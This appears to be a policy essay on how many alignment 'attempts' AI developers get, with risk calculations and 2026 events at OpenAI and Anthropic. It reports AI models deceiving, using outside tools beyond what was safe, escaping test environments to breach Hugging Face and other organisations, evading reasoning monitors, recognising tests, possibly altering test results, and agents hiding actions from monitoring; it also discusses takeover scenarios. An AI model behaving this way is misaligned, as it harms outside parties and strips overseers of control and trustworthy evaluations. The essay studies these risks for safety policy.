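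The framework also partly accounts for the world's defences. The High threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks depends partly on whether a model can break into many well-protected systems, so better protection raises the capability needed to reach it. Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also contribute to cyberdefence and pandemic preparedness, which could raise the fatal level.

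In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework because its Astra model was close to the Critical threshold for cyber capability. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the threshold and said that it required stronger safeguards. The revision wasn't a surprise, since OpenAI had promised in the 2025 framework to make an update before any model got that far, but it shows that a company can rewrite its own rule just as the rule is about to apply.

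A capability threshold determines when a developer has to take precautions, but not how sure the developer must be that they work. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on their alignment at that stage. This restriction reduces the harm a misaligned model could do, however likely misalignment is.

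### Which remedies and objections fit each claim

| If the problem is | Policies that would help |
|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Slower growth in capability, cheaper retraining, more computing power for alignment work |
| Too little confidence | Better tests with different blind spots, research into why training works, a minimum standard of evidence before deployment |
| Failures that nobody can undo | Stronger defences, limits on what AI systems can do and reach, keeping power widely spread |

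A policy aimed at the wrong problem may achieve little. Cheaper retraining doesn't help a company whose test passes aligned and misaligned systems equally often. Setting a minimum standard of evidence doesn't produce the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to be a hundred times more reliable than one designed about twenty years earlier, although engineers had not become correspondingly better at checking whether systems met such requirements.

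Similarly, pointing out that companies retrain their models all the time answers only the claim that attempts are scarce. The companies might still be unable to tell which of their models are aligned, and one of those models might be above the fatal capability level. The moon landing shows that people can sometimes become confident enough without rehearsing the whole mission, but that doesn't mean AI developers have done so, or that anyone would survive if they were wrong.

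Another objection is that no technology is 99.9% safe, so it is unreasonable to demand this of AI. That is an argument against a very high c, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's position, because he expects developers to miss even a far more lenient standard.

If AI systems will never reach the capability level at which a failure could kill everyone, no attempt is critical. Developers can then keep learning from their failures and can reasonably accept less confidence before each release, although a failure could still kill thousands of people.

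However, anyone who relies on this argument has to be confident in it. Carlsmith observes that if people avoid a catastrophe only because an AI system couldn't cause one, relying on the claim that it couldn't is itself a critical try. Capability measurements can be too low, and OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Suppose a company is 90% sure that its system is below the fatal level and 50% sure that it is aligned. If the two judgments are independent, and any misaligned system above the fatal level would cause a catastrophe, the risk is 10% × 50%, or 5%. The company could cut this to 1% by becoming 90% sure that the system is aligned, or 98% sure that it is below the fatal level. More attempts with the same methods and the same test would not change the company's confidence in either judgment.

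## How many attempts developers get, and what each one risks

The calculations so far assumed five, ten or twenty attempts. The number a real company gets depends on how much an attempt costs, how long it takes, how close competitors are, and whether the company accepts that a bad result is a failure. In 2026 developers also found that an attempt can do harm before they deploy anything.

### What limits the allowance

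A failure costs most when the developer has to restart training from scratch, and less when it can return to the base model. Someone replying to MacDermott's post imagined training runs that cost $10 billion each, and supposed that a company might discard several before giving up on its approach.

Safety measures make each attempt more expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to the company's frontier research. Its new monitoring adds 20% to computing costs. If a whole attempt cost 20% more, a budget for six attempts would cover only five.

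OpenAI's recent releases give a rough idea of how long an attempt takes. The company announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. At that pace, a company could make about seven attempts a year. The true number may be lower, because OpenAI could have started work on the new model before shelving the old one.

Competitors limit how long a company can keep trying. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. At 50 days per attempt, a lead of that size leaves time for two more attempts. Companies also compete for investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

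A company that is clearly ahead can wait longer, but perhaps not much longer. When OpenAI shelved its model, thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. OpenAI released an upgrade seven weeks later, so Anthropic would have had time for about one attempt.

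Finally, people in the company have to believe the bad result. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internal workings alone is unlikely to persuade them to do anything expensive. For example, a probe might detect signs of deception when nobody can point to anything the model did wrong. Even solid evidence of bad behaviour may not stop the company from releasing the system, and if it doesn't, it makes no difference how many more attempts the company could have made.

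### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and overreach were visible faults. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain of OpenAI said that the model sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision to hold the model back as normal business, since it would not have been good for users. We can therefore infer little from this case about whether OpenAI would hold back a model that users would like but that had failed a subtler test.

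Shelving the model added at least one attempt. OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model and build later GPT-6 models from it. Reusing the base would make the next attempts cheaper but also more alike, because every model built on it would start with any fault that came from pretraining.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed, and its alignment results were mostly similar to those of GPT-6 Astra. But the system card, which thezvi quotes, reports that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the model refuses after finding it less resistant to jailbreaks. If the new model is better at recognising tests and evading monitors, the same score is weaker evidence of alignment than it was for GPT-6 Astra.

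Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Whoever decides this also decides whether a developer that runs out of attempts stops or deploys a rejected system.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After its models broke into outside systems in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

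OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a model in training reached a public chatbot. This pause covered its most capable models, but GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

A pause leaves time for fewer attempts if the release date stays the same. These two pauses lasted 25 days in total, half the time between the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its successor. If the company delays the release by the length of the pause, it keeps its attempts but loses some of its lead over competitors.

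The September pause may also have made later attempts safer. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environment, then repaired weaknesses they found. It said the agents found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an outside review earlier that year in which Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

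### Pledges, appeals and safety cases

Some AI companies used to promise to stop if their safeguards were inadequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes earlier policies that set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

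Giving up the pledge to wait removes attempts, because a company that has made the pledge can keep repairing its system while a competitor catches up. Without it, the company may feel it has to go ahead. Redwood Research also suggests that well-enforced commitments made in advance could trigger a response to evidence that would otherwise persuade too few people, and giving up the pledge removes that protection too.

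Anthropic has still slowed down at times. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says that Anthropic postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety and also suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Voluntary delays like these can give a company time for more attempts, but competitors can't rely on them and may be less willing to wait.

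In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asks for an extra year or two. At 50 days per attempt, that would allow 7 to 14 more attempts, far more than the other measures of 2026 offered. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who could make its tests more trustworthy but wouldn't give it more time. The extra time would have to come from coordination, since a company that slows down alone loses its lead.

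The proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, would reduce the number of attempts a company can make in a given period. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, and doesn't cover deployment.

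The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommendations. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because training might then teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm.

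OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI said that these and other new requirements were slowing its releases. The delay is worthwhile if the requirements keep the tests reliable.

### Harm during an attempt

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during testing. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

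People could try again after each of these incidents. We can't infer from them how likely an attempt is to do grave harm, but they show that attempts inside a company carry some risk. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The formula for at least one success in N attempts also gives the chance of at least one harmful attempt. If, for illustration, each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of doing grave harm before deployment, the combined risk is 2.5% over five attempts and 9.5% over twenty. If better containment cuts the risk per attempt by a tenth after every attempt, the combined risk over twenty is 4.3%. If the risk per attempt instead grows by a tenth each time because the systems are becoming more capable, the combined risk is 25%.

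Stricter testing adds to this risk because developers need more attempts before a system passes. Suppose a company with MacDermott's numbers keeps trying until a system passes, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of doing grave harm. With one test, the company needs 5.6 attempts on average, and the chance of grave harm along the way is 2.7%. If a system has to pass four independent tests, the company needs 15 attempts on average, and the chance of grave harm rises to 7.1%. But the chance that the passing system is misaligned falls from 50% to 0.1%.

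On these numbers, the four tests reduce the overall risk if a misaligned release has more than about a 9% chance of doing equally serious harm. Otherwise, the extra attempts are more dangerous than the releases they prevent. A company that wants to set a high standard for release therefore also needs good containment during training and testing.

### The systems that come after a success

A developer that finally releases an aligned system will soon start work on the next one. If each of 50 later systems independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. With 69 systems, the chance is just over 50%.

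These systems arrive faster when more companies build them. One company releasing a system every 50 days would need almost seven years to reach 50 systems, while four companies each releasing at that pace would need less than two. Systems that never reach the public also count if staff use them. Exame reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think some models may never be released, but Anthropic says keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk.

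The least careful developer can account for most of the total risk. Suppose five companies each release ten systems. Four have a risk of 0.1% per system, and the fifth has a risk of 3% per system. The total risk is 29%. It falls only to 28% if the four careful companies halve their risk, but to 17% if the careless one does. A company that uses its extra attempts to become even safer may therefore reduce the total risk less than it would by sharing its methods with a careless competitor.

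### What shared designs change

The 39% figure assumes that the systems fail independently. If all 50 used the same design, and that design was either safe every time or catastrophic every time, a 1% risk per system would also be a 1% risk for the whole series. If half of each system's risk came from a shared flaw and half from faults of its own, the total would be about 23%. So if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, using similar designs makes a catastrophe less likely overall, as long as the average risk per system stays the same.

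Variety among AI systems is a danger when each one is powerful enough to take over alone, but it protects people when a catastrophe requires many systems to fail together, as in some of Carlsmith's cases. Suppose ten systems each have a 10% chance of turning against people, and they can take over only if at least five do. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five turn is about 0.2%. If they all share the same flaw and so turn together, it is 10%.

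Systems are also connected because each generation helps to build the next. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The system card warns that such a model could alter test results or produce unsuitable training data, and that this might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. If nobody noticed, it could weaken the safety measures for future models, so a false pass today could raise the risk of every later system.

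### Why the risk per system has to keep falling

If every new system carries the same risk, however small, a catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of systems grows. In an endless series of independent systems, the overall chance of catastrophe can stay below some limit short of certainty only if the individual risks have a finite sum, which may not be true even if each risk is smaller than the last.

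The table shows original calculations for four series that all start with a 1% risk.

| How the risk changes | Total risk after 10 systems | After 50 systems | If the series never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 39% | Approaches 100% |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 2.9% | 4.4% | Approaches 100%, but extremely slowly |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

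The total in the second row eventually approaches 100%, but reaching 50% would take about 10^30 systems. In practice, how fast the risk falls over the next few dozen systems matters more than whether the total eventually approaches 100%.

Misalignment hasn't fallen steadily across recent models. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's computer-use tests, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse aligned than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about the same. These tests don't measure the risk of catastrophe, which could have changed differently. thezvi thinks that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing.

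The total risk can also stay low if the series ends, for example because an aligned and very capable AI system can reliably align its successors, or because people stop building more powerful systems. On 22 November, according to Exame, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. The companies haven't committed to one. If they adopted a limit and later lifted it, developers would still build the remaining systems, so the delay would reduce the total risk only if developers used it to make each system safer.
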